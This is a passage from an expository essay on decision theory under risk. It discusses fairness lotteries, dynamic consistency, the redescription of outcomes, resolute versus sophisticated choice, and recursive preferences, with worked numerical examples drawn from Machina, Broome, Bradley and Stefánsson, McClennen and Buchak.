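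An experimenter who controls the whole tree can still test the theory. The experimenter can infer V from the mother's one-shot choices, then run the toss after she has announced what heads and tails mean. If the mother ranks the fair coin first and then grants Benjamin a second toss, she is not maximizing V over the tree, so the theory does not describe her behavior.

The timing of an experiment also matters. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) applied Machina's proposal to David Schmeidler's model of people who are cautious when they do not know the odds. In that model, the weights a person puts on events need not add up as probabilities do. They found that someone who satisfies Schmeidler's axioms at the start may violate them after she learns something, although she remains averse to uncertainty. An experimenter who tested the axioms only then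 could reject a model that described her correctly at the start. Similarly, someone who met the mother just after Abigail's win would find that she ranks Abigail above a toss and a toss above Benjamin, and might conclude that Abigail is her favourite.

### Only risks that change the options

Gul and Lantto draw a narrower lesson from Machina's remark about consumed risk. They argue that a chance event should change how an agent chooses only if it has changed what she can choose from. If all her options are still open, she has not really borne any risk, and she should choose as she would have at the start. Their rule, which they call weak consequentialism, makes another toss acceptable for the mother.

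Whether the toss changed her options depends on what we count as an option. If an option is something that can still happen, she has all the options she started with, including tossing a fair coin. If it is a division of chances over the whole decision tree, she can still divide the chances evenly, but only by giving Abigail the treat. Gul and Lantto count only what can still happen. Their rule therefore includes a limited form of dynamic separability, and Machina can object to it on the same grounds.

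They prove that, under their assumptions about the agent's ranking, anyone who follows the rule behaves as if she maximized expected utility within each decision tree, using a utility function that can differ from one tree to another. What might have happened can therefore still affect her choices, but within a single tree the rule excludes the mother's preference for the coin.

### Who is begging the question

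Machina's critics can make the same accusation against him, because he assumes that a risk still matters after an agent has borne it, which anyone who accepts dynamic separability denies. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* explains the disagreement by asking which preferences we should use to judge whether an agent is serving her own ends. Its "open prospects" standard uses her preferences among the prospects still open to her, while its "initial prospects" standard uses her present preferences among those she faced at the outset.

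By the standard of open prospects, an agent should choose afresh at each decision point, so she does nothing wrong if she abandons a plan she used to prefer. By the standard of initial prospects, she should carry out the plan even if she would choose differently on meeting the options afresh. The critics' argument requires both that she choose afresh and that she be wrong to abandon the plan, but neither standard supports both claims. Machina's remark about consumed risk aligns him with the standard of initial prospects, which the paper finds intuitively implausible.

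However, the two sides do not have the same burden of proof. Benjamin accuses his mother of failing by her own standard. She can answer by pointing to a standard that she accepts and meets, such as V applied to the whole tree, and she does not have to persuade anyone else to adopt it. Machina would beg the question if he went further and claimed that a mother who disregards the first toss is irrational.

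This defense has a drawback. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that if attitudes to chances count as ends in their own right, no general principle can connect an agent's ranking of prospects with her ranking of outcomes. She might value certainty so much that she chooses a sure prospect over a risky one that would leave her better off whatever happens. Or she might toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and refuse a free extra piece for one of them if he wins, because their prospects would then be less equal. We cannot criticize these choices without criticizing her attitude to chances.

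The geometric evaluator would add the extra candy, since her score rises whenever either party's expected utility does. But Machina's reply alone gives no reason to defend her rather than the person who refuses. Bradley and Stefánsson offer a reason to take the mother's attitude seriously. They hold that chances are objective features of her situation and that having a chance can benefit a child, so by tossing the coin she distributes a good between two people. They add that if we included this benefit in the description of the outcome, an approach associated with the philosopher John Broome, she would satisfy dynamic separability, at least formally.

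## Writing the fairness of the procedure into the outcome

The case against the mother assumed three possible outcomes: Abigail gets the treat, Benjamin gets it, or nobody does. A defender can dispute this list, because "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat without a toss" are different outcomes. In the second, Benjamin never had a chance. If the mother prefers the first, she prefers tossing the coin simply because it leads to a better outcome, whichever way it lands.

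Suppose a child who goes without the treat is worse off by a further 0.1 if the mother treated that child unfairly. Suppose also that the mother now ranks her options by the plain average, the rule that earlier left her indifferent between the coin and a gift.

| What happens | Abigail's utility | Benjamin's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail gets the treat without a toss | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
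| Abigail gets it after winning a fair toss | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Benjamin gets it after winning a fair toss | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Abigail wins the toss, but Benjamin gets it anyway | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Before the toss, the mother values tossing the coin at 0.6 and giving the treat outright at 0.55. After Abigail wins, giving her the treat is worth 0.6 and tossing again only 0.575, because half the time Abigail would lose a treat she had already won fairly. The mother therefore tosses once and abides by the result, and her preferences satisfy independence, separability and dynamic consistency.

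Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call this a common response to Diamond. They note that it also makes the preference for a lottery formally consistent with utilitarianism, because the harm of unfair treatment counts toward each person's wellbeing. Diamond's example would then not refute Harsanyi. Whether this response succeeds depends on whether unfairness belongs in the description of an outcome.

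### Broome's account of fairness

John Broome, who developed this approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991), thinks of fairness in terms of claims. He has said that fairness requires satisfying claims proportionally rather than maximizing anything, which makes it comparative. This can have severe consequences. *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of three people with equal claims to a good, where we can satisfy either one person's claim or the claims of the other two. Either choice treats equal claims unequally, so we could be fair only by giving the good to nobody.

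The mother could meet this standard of fairness perfectly by throwing the treat away, so fairness cannot be all that matters to her. A coin toss still satisfies only one claim, but it gives equal claims equal chances, which an outright gift does not.

This account also answers the argument from mutual exclusivity, the main support for independence. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) report in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Broome himself asks how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. The mother does not have to claim that it can, because if she gives Abigail the treat without a toss, the unfairness to Benjamin is part of what actually happens.

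Bradley and Stefánsson interpret the same facts differently. In their example, a patient dies because the hospital gave its only kidney to someone with an equal need. We find this less bad if the hospital held a fair lottery, because the patient would have lived if the draw had gone the other way. On their reading, the value of what happened depends on what could have happened. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) builds a decision theory on this idea.

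### If every difference counts

Broome saw that one could defend any choice by describing outcomes more finely. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These circular preferences violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z.

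Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Staying home now counts as two different outcomes, one at the top of his ranking and the other at the bottom, so his preferences are no longer circular. If we accept every distinction of this kind, no set of choices can violate transitivity.

The same is true of independence. Take any ranking of lotteries at all, and let V(L) be the number it assigns to lottery L. Describe each outcome as having come from its lottery, so that "Abigail gets the treat" becomes "Abigail gets the treat from L", and give every outcome of L the utility V(L). The expected utility of L is then

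p₁V(L) + p₂V(L) + … + pₙV(L) = V(L)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The geometric evaluator now maximizes expected utility, but so does someone who thinks that a 37 per cent chance is the best chance to have. Even a mother who gives in to every request for another toss could say that treats are better after more tosses.

Broome proposes two ways to prevent this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction but require an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless their difference makes a preference rational. Either rule requires anyone who relies on a distinction to justify it. The mother can do so by appealing to fairness, but someone who simply likes 37 per cent chances cannot justify the preference.

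Raiffa's chooser shows that the restriction rules out more than eccentric tastes. People often explain the typical Allais choices by regret, since ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a sure million. But Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) point out that a chooser who knows which ball she drew can avoid this regret by taking the million, whatever the other balls would have paid. Regret therefore gives her no reason to take the gamble in one tree and the million in the other. The coin toss, by contrast, changes how the mother has treated each child.

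Machina's defense only required the mother to point to her own standard. Under Broome's restriction, she must also maintain that unfairness is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another, which a critic who thinks lost chances are worthless will deny. According to Mamou, Broome used this point against moderate Humeans, who hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other. A Humean cannot accept either of Broome's rules, since both condemn some preferences taken on their own.

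Mamou also discusses James Dreier's attempt to avoid the problem without Broome's restrictions. Dreier would let Maurice distinguish two ways of staying home if he really cares about the difference. Maurice could show that he does by preferring "home when I could have gone to Rome" to mountaineering, although nobody could offer him that choice. The mother would pass a similar test if she would rather Benjamin had the treat after a fair toss than Abigail had it without one.

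Mamou objects that the test can fail people whose reasons are as good as Maurice's. Someone might have the same circular preferences because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. Her reason concerns Rome, so she need not pass a test about two ways of staying home. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a problem's description captures what matters to the agent, and so cannot settle whether that description is legitimate.

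### Lotteries that nobody could hold

Finer descriptions cause a further problem, because expected utility theory requires a ranking of every lottery over its outcomes, including impossible lotteries. Once "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of these lotteries gives it probability 1, even though a toss that Abigail is certain to win is not fair. If the mother slightly favours Abigail, independence requires her to rank this impossible lottery above a real fair toss.

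The same thing happens if we mix the two outright gifts. The mixture gives an even chance of "Abigail gets the treat without a toss" and "Benjamin gets the treat without a toss", so both outcomes are described as involving no draw even though a draw selects between them. Under independence, the mother cannot rank this mixture above both gifts. She can satisfy independence and still toss her coin, since the toss leads to different outcomes.

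A defender could leave out the impossible lotteries, but independence would then no longer restrict the mother's choices among things she could actually do. If each outcome's description includes the lottery that produced it, mixing that outcome with anything else gives it a probability that contradicts the description.

Bradley and Stefánsson see "a core of truth" in the redescription defense, but say it does not settle how to redescribe outcomes or whether this can be done without contradiction. They use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's framework, in which an agent ranks propositions, including propositions about chances. Jeffrey leaves the impossible proposition out of the ranking, so the mother never has to rank a fair toss with a certain winner. His theory also does not assume separability.

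In their version, an outcome's utility can depend on the lottery it came from, as in the formula that fit every ranking. They acknowledge that the theory may be too permissive without further constraints. What we can conclude about the mother therefore depends on how much value they assume chances have.

### Chances as goods

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, as money does for most people. For example, going from no chance of a kidney to a half chance would be worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. Suppose that a chance p of the treat is worth √p of the treat. A half chance is worth about 0.71, so a fair toss gives the two children chances worth about 1.41 in total, compared with 1 if their mother gives the treat to one of them outright, and a mother who only adds up benefits will toss the coin.

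If a chance p is worth only p², each half chance is worth 0.25, so the toss produces half as much good as the gift. Bradley and Stefánsson use this function to illustrate the attitudes of people who dislike risk for its own sake. A mother who only adds up benefits would then not toss the coin, but one who dislikes inequality strongly enough might.

They prove a general condition for cases where everyone has the same attitude to risk. It compares two levels of good. The first is the level that, if both people had it, would be as good overall as giving the prize to one of them. The second is the sure level that each person would find as good as the fair lottery. The lottery is better than the outright gift if and only if the first level is lower than the second. For the geometric evaluator, the levels are 0.447 and 0.6, the scores she gave the gift and the coin.

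Bradley and Stefánsson support diminishing value by pointing out that it explains why people prefer bets with known odds. They also hold that a chance is good for a person whether or not she wants it, so Benjamin would have benefited from the toss even if he hadn't cared about it. On their hypothesis, a mother who maximizes total good may prefer a biased coin if chances lose value at different rates for the two children. They accept this, but think she should normally treat people as if they had the same attitude to risk, partly because she rarely knows enough about how they differ.

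### Three claimants and a small cost

The 2025 paper tests this account on a case in which abandoning the plan has a real advantage. A planner can give a good to R outright or toss a coin between B and G. The good is worth slightly less to B or G than to R, by ε.

| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Chances for R, B and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to R | R gets 1 | R gets 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
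| Toss between B and G | B gets 1 − ε | G gets 1 − ε | 0, ½, ½ |

Giving the good to R has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so State Dominance favours it. But the toss divides the chances more evenly, and a planner who cares about this will choose the toss if ε is small. After the toss, she can still give the good to R and avoid the loss. If she considers only the remaining outcomes, she will do this after both heads and tails, so neither B nor G ever had a chance.

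A planner who foresaw this would give the good to R at the start. Bradley and Stefánsson find this conclusion too pessimistic, because people regularly toss coins to treat each other fairly, even though they could always go back on the result.

They give the same reason they gave against a second toss. If the planner now gave the good to R, she would destroy the benefit that B and G received from their half chances. She would gain ε but lose something she values more, so her best choice after the toss is to carry out her plan. Because she can foresee this, she can rationally choose the toss.

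It is unclear how anyone could destroy a benefit that B and G have already had. Machina compared past risk to a meal already eaten, which can't be undone. The argument works better if B's chance depended all along on what the planner would do if the coin landed heads. By keeping to her plan, she then makes it true that B and G had equal chances.

This reason for keeping a plan can conflict with Machina's formula. Suppose the planner is a geometric evaluator, ε is 0.1, and going without is worth 0.2 as before. The toss between B and G scores 0.393 and the gift to R scores 0.342. But if she gives the good to R when the coin lands heads, and still intends it for G on tails, her score over the whole tree is 0.404. Under Machina's formula, she should therefore take the good from B. She could have avoided the conflict by tossing between R and G from the start, but if she has already announced a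 toss between B and G, the benefit she gave B is her only reason to keep to it.

### Two ways to model the same choice

Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether the planner violates separability. If an outcome includes only who gets how much of the good, she violates it, since she gives the good to B because of a chance she gave in the past. They class this as what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

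If we count the chances she gave B and R as part of the outcome, giving the good to B has a better outcome than giving it to R. She then satisfies separability, though perhaps only in letter, because separability was supposed to make the past irrelevant. We must also describe the one-shot choice in the same detail, or the planner will violate reduction. Under that description, State Dominance no longer forbids the toss, contrary to what Diamond thought. She carries out her plan under either description.

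### Whose treat it is now

The explanation that the winner now owns the treat does not require chances to have value of their own. Bradley and Stefánsson trace it to the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen. In Broome's terms, the children's claims were equal before the toss and are unequal after it, so the mother can give Abigail the treat without treating equal claims unequally. The same explanation implies that B should keep the good, however much better off R would be with it.

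Ownership cannot explain why the mother should toss a coin at all, so she still needs a reason to care about equal chances. But ownership does give her a reason to refuse a second toss, and that reason does not depend on how much a past chance is worth. The two explanations differ if she decides privately what heads and tails will mean and tosses the coin without telling the children. It is hard to see how Abigail could own the treat by winning a toss she has never heard of. Yet if chances are goods, both children have benefited from the toss, and a second one would still take something away from Abigail.

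## Sophisticated and resolute choosers

The mother can say that a second toss would take something away from Abigail, but a gambler at Raiffa's urn wrongs nobody by changing her mind about a white ball. If the gambler still has a reason to carry out a plan that she would not pick if she were choosing now, that reason has to come from the way she makes decisions over time.

### Three ways to face a later choice

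In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz described a consumer who plans the best way to spread his spending over time and later departs from the plan, although everything has turned out as he expected. The philosopher Edward McClennen notes in *Connections* (1990) that the technical part of Strotz's article mostly concerns people who overvalue what they will consume soon.

Strotz distinguished two kinds of chooser. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will keep to it, and does the same at the next choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want at each later point and adopts the best plan that she would carry out.

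Lotito illustrates the difference with an example from Hammond (1976). A man would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. He knows that once he starts he will be addicted and will prefer to go on. If he is naive, he starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he will not stop, so he never starts.

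McClennen added a third kind of chooser, the resolute chooser, who adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even where she would choose differently if she faced the later choice on its own. A resolute man in Hammond's example takes the drug and then stops, which gives him the outcome he likes best. Most people will doubt that he can stop, but it is easier to believe that a mother can hand over a treat as she said she would.

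### Rhoda at Raiffa's urn

When orange balls in Raiffa's urn paid nothing, Ann was a naive chooser, Beth a resolute one and Carla a sophisticated one. When orange balls pay $1 million, the urn is a problem for people with different preferences, such as Rhoda, an imaginary agent whom Buchak borrows in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* from her critic, the philosopher Briggs.

Rhoda maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that Lara Buchak had proposed in an earlier book. To apply it, list the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start from the worst and add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

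REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better, and so on. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Rhoda has r(p) = p², so she counts a half chance of an improvement as a quarter. A bet that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 25 to her, so she would rather have a sure 50.

Suppose that her utility is 0 for winning nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. An orange ball pays $1 million, and a white ball lets her choose between $1 million and the gamble.

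| | Take the million | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| As a plan, before the draw | 1 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| As a choice on its own, after a white ball | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.653 |

Before the draw, planning to take the gamble would mean giving up a certain $1 million. The 1 per cent chance of nothing lowers the plan's value to her by 0.0199, and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million raises it by only 0.01. Once she has drawn a white ball, the gamble looks much better to her than the million.

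If Rhoda is naive, she announces the million but takes the gamble, so she ends up with the lottery she ranked second. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would take the gamble, and announces the gamble. She abandons no plan, but she gets the same lottery, because Raiffa's tree offers no way to avoid the later choice. If she is resolute, she announces the million and takes it. She gets the lottery she ranked first only in this case, and she has to turn down a gamble that she would accept if offered it away from the urn.

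### Paying to have one's hands tied

McClennen wanted to show that sophistication puts a chooser at a disadvantage. Lotito reports McClennen's payoffs, which come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A chooser draws one of 100 tickets, 34 of which win. If she draws a winner, she may take $2,400 or a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Before the draw, she can instead sign up for a side deal that pays $2,401 for a winning ticket and $1 for a losing one.

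Like many people, she prefers a sure $2,400 to the gamble, but prefers 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. She also prefers the 33 chances of $2,500 to the side deal, since an extra dollar makes little difference. So at the start, her favourite plan is to draw and gamble.

If she is naive, she adopts this plan, draws a winner and takes the $2,400. The side deal would have left her a dollar better off whichever ticket she drew. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would take the $2,400, so she signs up for the side deal. So far, it is only by her own initial ranking that we can say she has done worse than a resolute chooser who draws and gambles. With a losing ticket, she is a dollar ahead of the resolute chooser.

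McClennen now brings in an entrepreneur who, for a modest fee of $1, will make the later choice for the chooser according to her instructions. If she still prefers her favourite plan to the side deal when the plan pays $1 less in every event, she hires him. The table shows what each kind of chooser ends up with. The 34 winning tickets include one on which the gamble would fail.

| Chooser | 66 losing tickets | 33 tickets on which the gamble pays | 1 ticket on which it fails |
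|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Sophisticated, with the side deal | $1 | $2,401 | $2,401 |
| Sophisticated, with a hired agent | −$1 | $2,499 | −$1 |
| Resolute | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

The sophisticated chooser who hires the entrepreneur is a dollar poorer than the resolute chooser in every event. As McClennen puts it in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he could have done better by serving "as his own agent" and avoiding the fee.

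The mother can fall into the same position. Suppose she slightly favours Abigail and, judging afresh after a toss, would give her the treat whoever won. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, skips the toss and gives Abigail the treat, which scores 0.485. Now a neighbour offers to toss the coin and hand the treat to the winner in return for a bite, which lowers its value to the winner from 1 to 0.95. The mother accepts, because each child then has an expected utility of 0.575. If she had tossed the coin herself and kept to the result, she would have scored 0.6 and the winner would have had a whole treat.

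A mother with no favourite may not need the neighbour. Suppose there is time for at most three tosses before dinner. After the third she has to give one child the treat, and since she does not mind which, she can give it to the winner without going against her ranking. After the first or second toss, however, she would toss again whoever had won. If she is sophisticated, she realizes that only the last toss will count, waits until there is time for just one, and gets the full 0.6. Without a deadline, though, she has no last toss to reason backward from.

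### What reason she has to keep to the plan

Defenders of sophisticated choice reply, in an objection McClennen himself states, that the resolute chooser's plan was never open to her. They argue that a person always makes a later choice as she would if it had just come up, so she can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If so, anyone who tries to be resolute will behave like a naive chooser, and we cannot fault sophisticated choosers for missing out on a plan nobody could follow. Karni and Safra, whom Lotito cites, call it "self-deceiving" to adopt a plan while knowing that one will later prefer to drop it.

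McClennen answers by treating the person at different times as a series of selves who have to coordinate. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen thinks we can expect people to be resolute when failing to be would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. He calls an arrangement intrapersonally optimal if no other would be better for all the selves.

Lotito adapts an example from the economist Paul Grout that can be read as being about one person with two alternating moods. She has three chances to stop. If she stops at the first she gets d, at the second c and at the third b, and if she never stops she gets a. In her mood at the first and third chances, she ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c from best to worst. In her mood at the second, she ranks them a, d, c, b. Reasoning backward, she expects to stop at the third chance to get b. At the second chance she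 would prefer c to b, so she would stop there. At the first she prefers d to c, so she stops immediately and gets d. Yet in both moods she prefers a to d, and she can get a if she passes up b at the third chance.

McClennen's condition also covers the hired agent. A later self with a winning ticket faces the gamble either way, and would rather not have paid a dollar first. But the condition does not cover the side deal. Her later self prefers a sure $2,401 to the gamble if she has drawn a winner, and $1 to nothing if she has drawn a loser, so only her earlier self benefits from her being resolute. Taken strictly, the condition gives her a reason to stick to the gamble only when the alternative was to pay somebody to bind her.

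The philosopher David Gauthier, who also defends resolute choice, bases the reason to complete a plan on how a person ought to deliberate. He proposes that we judge ways of deliberating by how well our lives go if we use them. On this view, someone partway through a plan has reason to complete it if she can expect to do better by doing so than she could have expected had she never adopted it, even if some other act would now be better still. The gambler passes this test if she would otherwise have hired the agent and fails it if she would otherwise have taken the side deal. The mother who favours Abigail fails it whenever Benjamin wins, because without the toss Abigail would have had the treat.

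### A commitment or a preference

Part of the difficulty is that McClennen's readers understand resoluteness in two ways, both of which appear in Lotito's review. On the first, the resolute chooser makes a choice "he disprefers" because he has resolved to, so resoluteness is an inner commitment, close to willpower. On the second, his preferences depend on context. He ranks the options differently partway through a plan than he would if he met them on their own, so he does what he most wants to do when he keeps to the plan.

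If resoluteness is a commitment, we have to explain why it is rational to act against one's preferences at the moment of acting. If it is a matter of context, this conflict disappears, but the plan's history has to make a difference worth caring about. The mother can point to the chance that each child had, whereas Rhoda can point only to her earlier plan to take the million. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes McClennen's remark that weakness of will is a "sign of imperfect rationality", which suits the idea of a commitment better.

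Wlodek Rabinowicz developed a position between the two older ones. *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995), written in Swedish, discusses Teddy Seidenfeld's criticism of sophisticated violators of independence. In it, Rabinowicz pointed out that such people can avoid dynamic inconsistency by taking their own future behaviour into account. He named his own policy in *Wise Choice on Dynamic Decision-Making Without Independence* (1997) and returned to it in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020).

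A wise chooser reasons backward, as a sophisticated one does, but predicts her later choices differently. She asks what she now prefers to do, supposing that she has reached the later point by a particular route. The mother supposes that she has announced what heads and tails mean, tossed the coin and seen Abigail win. If on that supposition she wants Abigail to have the treat, she predicts that she will give it to her, so she tosses the coin without relying on willpower or a neighbour.

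Wise choice cannot help someone whose preferences do not depend on how she reached the choice. If Rhoda supposes that she has drawn a white ball and still prefers the gamble, she will predict that she will take it, just as a sophisticated chooser would. So wise choice, unlike resolute choice, does not guarantee that a chooser will get what she would have picked if she had decided everything at once. Rabinowicz also considers whether we can turn wise choice into sophisticated choice by redescribing the decision problem. He thinks we sometimes can, but with drawbacks and limits, as we might expect given the trouble that finer descriptions caused Broome's defenders.

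### Whether it is enough that resoluteness pays

Even if people can be resolute, it may not be rational for them to carry out every act their resolution requires. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case that shows the difference. An eccentric billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. You would benefit from being able to form that intention and keep it. But by the afternoon the money is already in your account, and drinking will only make you ill.

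Johan Gustafsson makes a similar point against resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). McClennen's table shows that resolute choosers end up with more, but it does not follow that a resolute chooser with a winning ticket is rational to take a gamble when she would rather have the $2,400. A defender who simply assumes that she can rationally do so is assuming what the critics deny. Gauthier answers that we have no better test of a way of deliberating than how well its users fare. His critics can accept that as advice about what sort of person to become and still ask what the person with the ticket should do now.

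A money pump is a sequence of choices by which someone gives up, for no gain, what she could have kept for free. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct one that resembles McClennen's hired agent. A person prefers X to Y, but knows that a piece of news will reverse this preference, whatever the news turns out to be. She is offered a slightly worse version of X. She can wait for the news and then choose between this version and Y, or pay a small penalty to commit to it now. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would switch to Y after the news, so she pays. The mother who favours Abigail can lose in the same way, with a toss as X and an outright gift to Abigail as Y.

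McClennen uses such losses as evidence against sophisticated choice, whereas Elga and Gustafsson conclude that the preferences are irrational, on the premise that only an irrational person is open to a money pump. They argue against people who dislike betting when they do not know the odds. To show that these people's preferences reverse, they assume a form of dynamic separability. They defend it with an example in which someone holding tickets in a draw from 1 to 500 learns that the number is either 5 or 18 and need only check what the tickets pay on those two numbers. This is hard to dispute for someone comparing her own tickets, but the mother and Benjamin disagree about separability itself.

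### What counts as an option

Buchak claimed that both sophisticated and resolute choice protect Rhoda from irrational sequences of choices, but Briggs objected that sophistication does not. In Briggs's example, Rhoda chooses between a₁, the certain $1 million, and a₂, the lottery that risks it for a chance at $5 million. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is white and to add a small bonus to whatever she ends up with.

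With a bonus worth 0.005, Rhoda values a₁ at 1 and a₂ with the bonus at 0.9951. If she accepts the information and the bonus, she will take the gamble when the ball is white, so accepting gives her a₂ with the bonus. If she is sophisticated, she therefore refuses both and takes a₁ without the bonus. But she could have accepted both and declined the gamble, which would have given her the million with the bonus, worth 1.005 to her and better than plain a₁ in every event.

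Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option is better in every event, and she accepts that a naive Rhoda is irrational. But she argues that the million with the bonus is not available to a sophisticated Rhoda, because there is no time at which she can choose it. Briggs replies that a strategy can be available even if it isn't available at any single time. Rhoda only has to take the bonus now and the million later, and she can do both.

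Buchak's answer depends on what an agent is. We can think of a person as a series of time-slices, each of which acts on its own preferences. Rhoda today can then influence Rhoda tomorrow only as she might influence another person, by offering rewards or removing options. She therefore has reason to be sophisticated, and also to deny that she can now choose what she will do later. Alternatively, we can think of her as one agent who acts over time. She can then choose a whole strategy, has no reason to treat her later choices as fixed while she deliberates, and ought to be resolute.

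To show what goes wrong for sophisticated Rhoda, Buchak imagines two people, one who decides whether to accept the information and another who decides whether to gamble. They end up with plain a₁, although both would be better off if the first accepted and the second declined the gamble. On the standard view in game theory, this is unfortunate, but neither acted irrationally, since each did the best she could given what the other would do. Some theorists hold instead that the pair ought to cooperate. Buchak notes that these theorists usually think people can decide jointly and each do their part, in which case Rhoda's time-slices can too.

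Buchak concludes that a theorist who wants both sophisticated choice and a ban on such losses must reject her theory, but that these two commitments do not fit together well. If so, the complaint about McClennen's entrepreneur has the same problem. If the chooser's later self is like another person, paying someone to bind her is no more foolish than paying a lawyer to bind a business partner, and if the two selves are one agent, she should not have needed to pay anyone. Buchak leaves open which view of agency is right, though she suggests that resolute choice may be best for anyone who thinks that a person's time-slices have a unity that separate people lack.

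### Predicting what a resolute chooser will do

Resolute choice is also hard to turn into a theory that predicts behaviour. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, observes that if someone satisfies separability, we can discover her preferences from isolated choices, and then need to know only whether she is naive or sophisticated to predict what she will do in any decision tree. If she violates separability, it is unclear which preferences her choices could reveal, or how those preferences combine with whatever process makes her resolute.

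He suggests keeping the separable preferences and adding a measure of how much each self will cooperate. The selves are parts of one mind, so they cannot bluff or hide their intentions from each other, which should make cooperation easier than it is between strangers. But a later self will give up only a limited amount of value compared with her best choice at that point.

Jaffray's procedure begins with a set of strategies that no other strategy beats outright. It then works backward from the end of the tree, with each self vetoing the strategies that would make her lose more than she is willing to tolerate. The first self then picks her favourite of the remaining strategies.

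In Briggs's example, the set contains the million with the bonus and the gamble with the bonus. After a white ball, Rhoda loses about 0.653 if she declines the gamble, nearly two thirds of the value she puts on $1 million. She accepts the information whether or not she can tolerate that loss. If she can, she ends up with the million and the bonus. If she cannot, her later self vetoes that strategy and she gambles. Rhoda ranks plain a₁ above the gamble with the bonus, but Jaffray's procedure has already removed plain a₁ because the million with the bonus beats it.

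The mother with no favourite needs less tolerance. If Abigail wins and Benjamin asks for another toss, she loses 0.153 by refusing, the difference between 0.6 and 0.447. Her single choices between gifts and coins would not show whether she would accept that loss, so Jaffray's analyst has to ask her.

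## Recursive preferences and giving up reduction

Carla, the sophisticated chooser at Raiffa's urn, replaces each later choice with a sum of money she finds equally good and then works backward, so she does not need a later self to cooperate. Economists call this procedure folding back and preferences of this kind recursive. A recursive chooser keeps dynamic consistency and separability but gives up reduction.

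### Replacing the last stage

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care when they learn the result of a lottery. Suppose a coin toss will decide how much someone can spend next year. She might want the toss to happen today rather than next year, even though she cannot use the information. No single utility function over payoffs can represent this preference, because the payoffs and their probabilities are the same either way. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus 1979) extended these preferences to strategies in decision problems with a fixed last period.

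Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, considered lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Under his compound independence axiom, a person who finds ticket A at least as good as ticket B must also find a lottery with A among its prizes at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place. She can therefore replace any ticket with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds exactly as good.

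Compound independence and reduction together imply the independence axiom, by nearly the same steps as in the decision tree. If an agent finds A at least as good as B, compound independence implies that getting ticket A with probability p, and ticket C otherwise, is at least as good for her as getting ticket B with probability p, and ticket C otherwise. Reduction then requires her to rank the corresponding one-stage mixtures the same way.

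Together with continuity, reduction and compound independence imply expected utility. But Segal shows that either axiom alone is compatible with any ranking of ordinary lotteries. Given a rule V for ordinary lotteries, someone who accepts reduction multiplies out the probabilities and applies V once. Someone who accepts compound independence applies V to each second-stage lottery, replaces it with its certainty equivalent, and applies V again. They agree about every ordinary lottery but may disagree about any lottery in which both stages involve chance.

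### Carla's choices in numbers

A specific rule for Carla shows how this protects the typical Allais choices. The economist Faruk Gul proposed a theory of disappointment aversion, in which results worse than the lottery as a whole weigh more heavily than better ones. Suppose Carla takes a weighted average of utilities in which disappointing results count double, and her utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million. After a white ball, the gamble is worth (10 × 1.15)/(10 + 2), or about 0.958, so she prefers the million.

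| An orange ball pays | Plan for a white ball | Value as a single lottery | Value in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Take the million | 1 | 1 |
| $1 million | Take the gamble | 0.995 | 0.992 |
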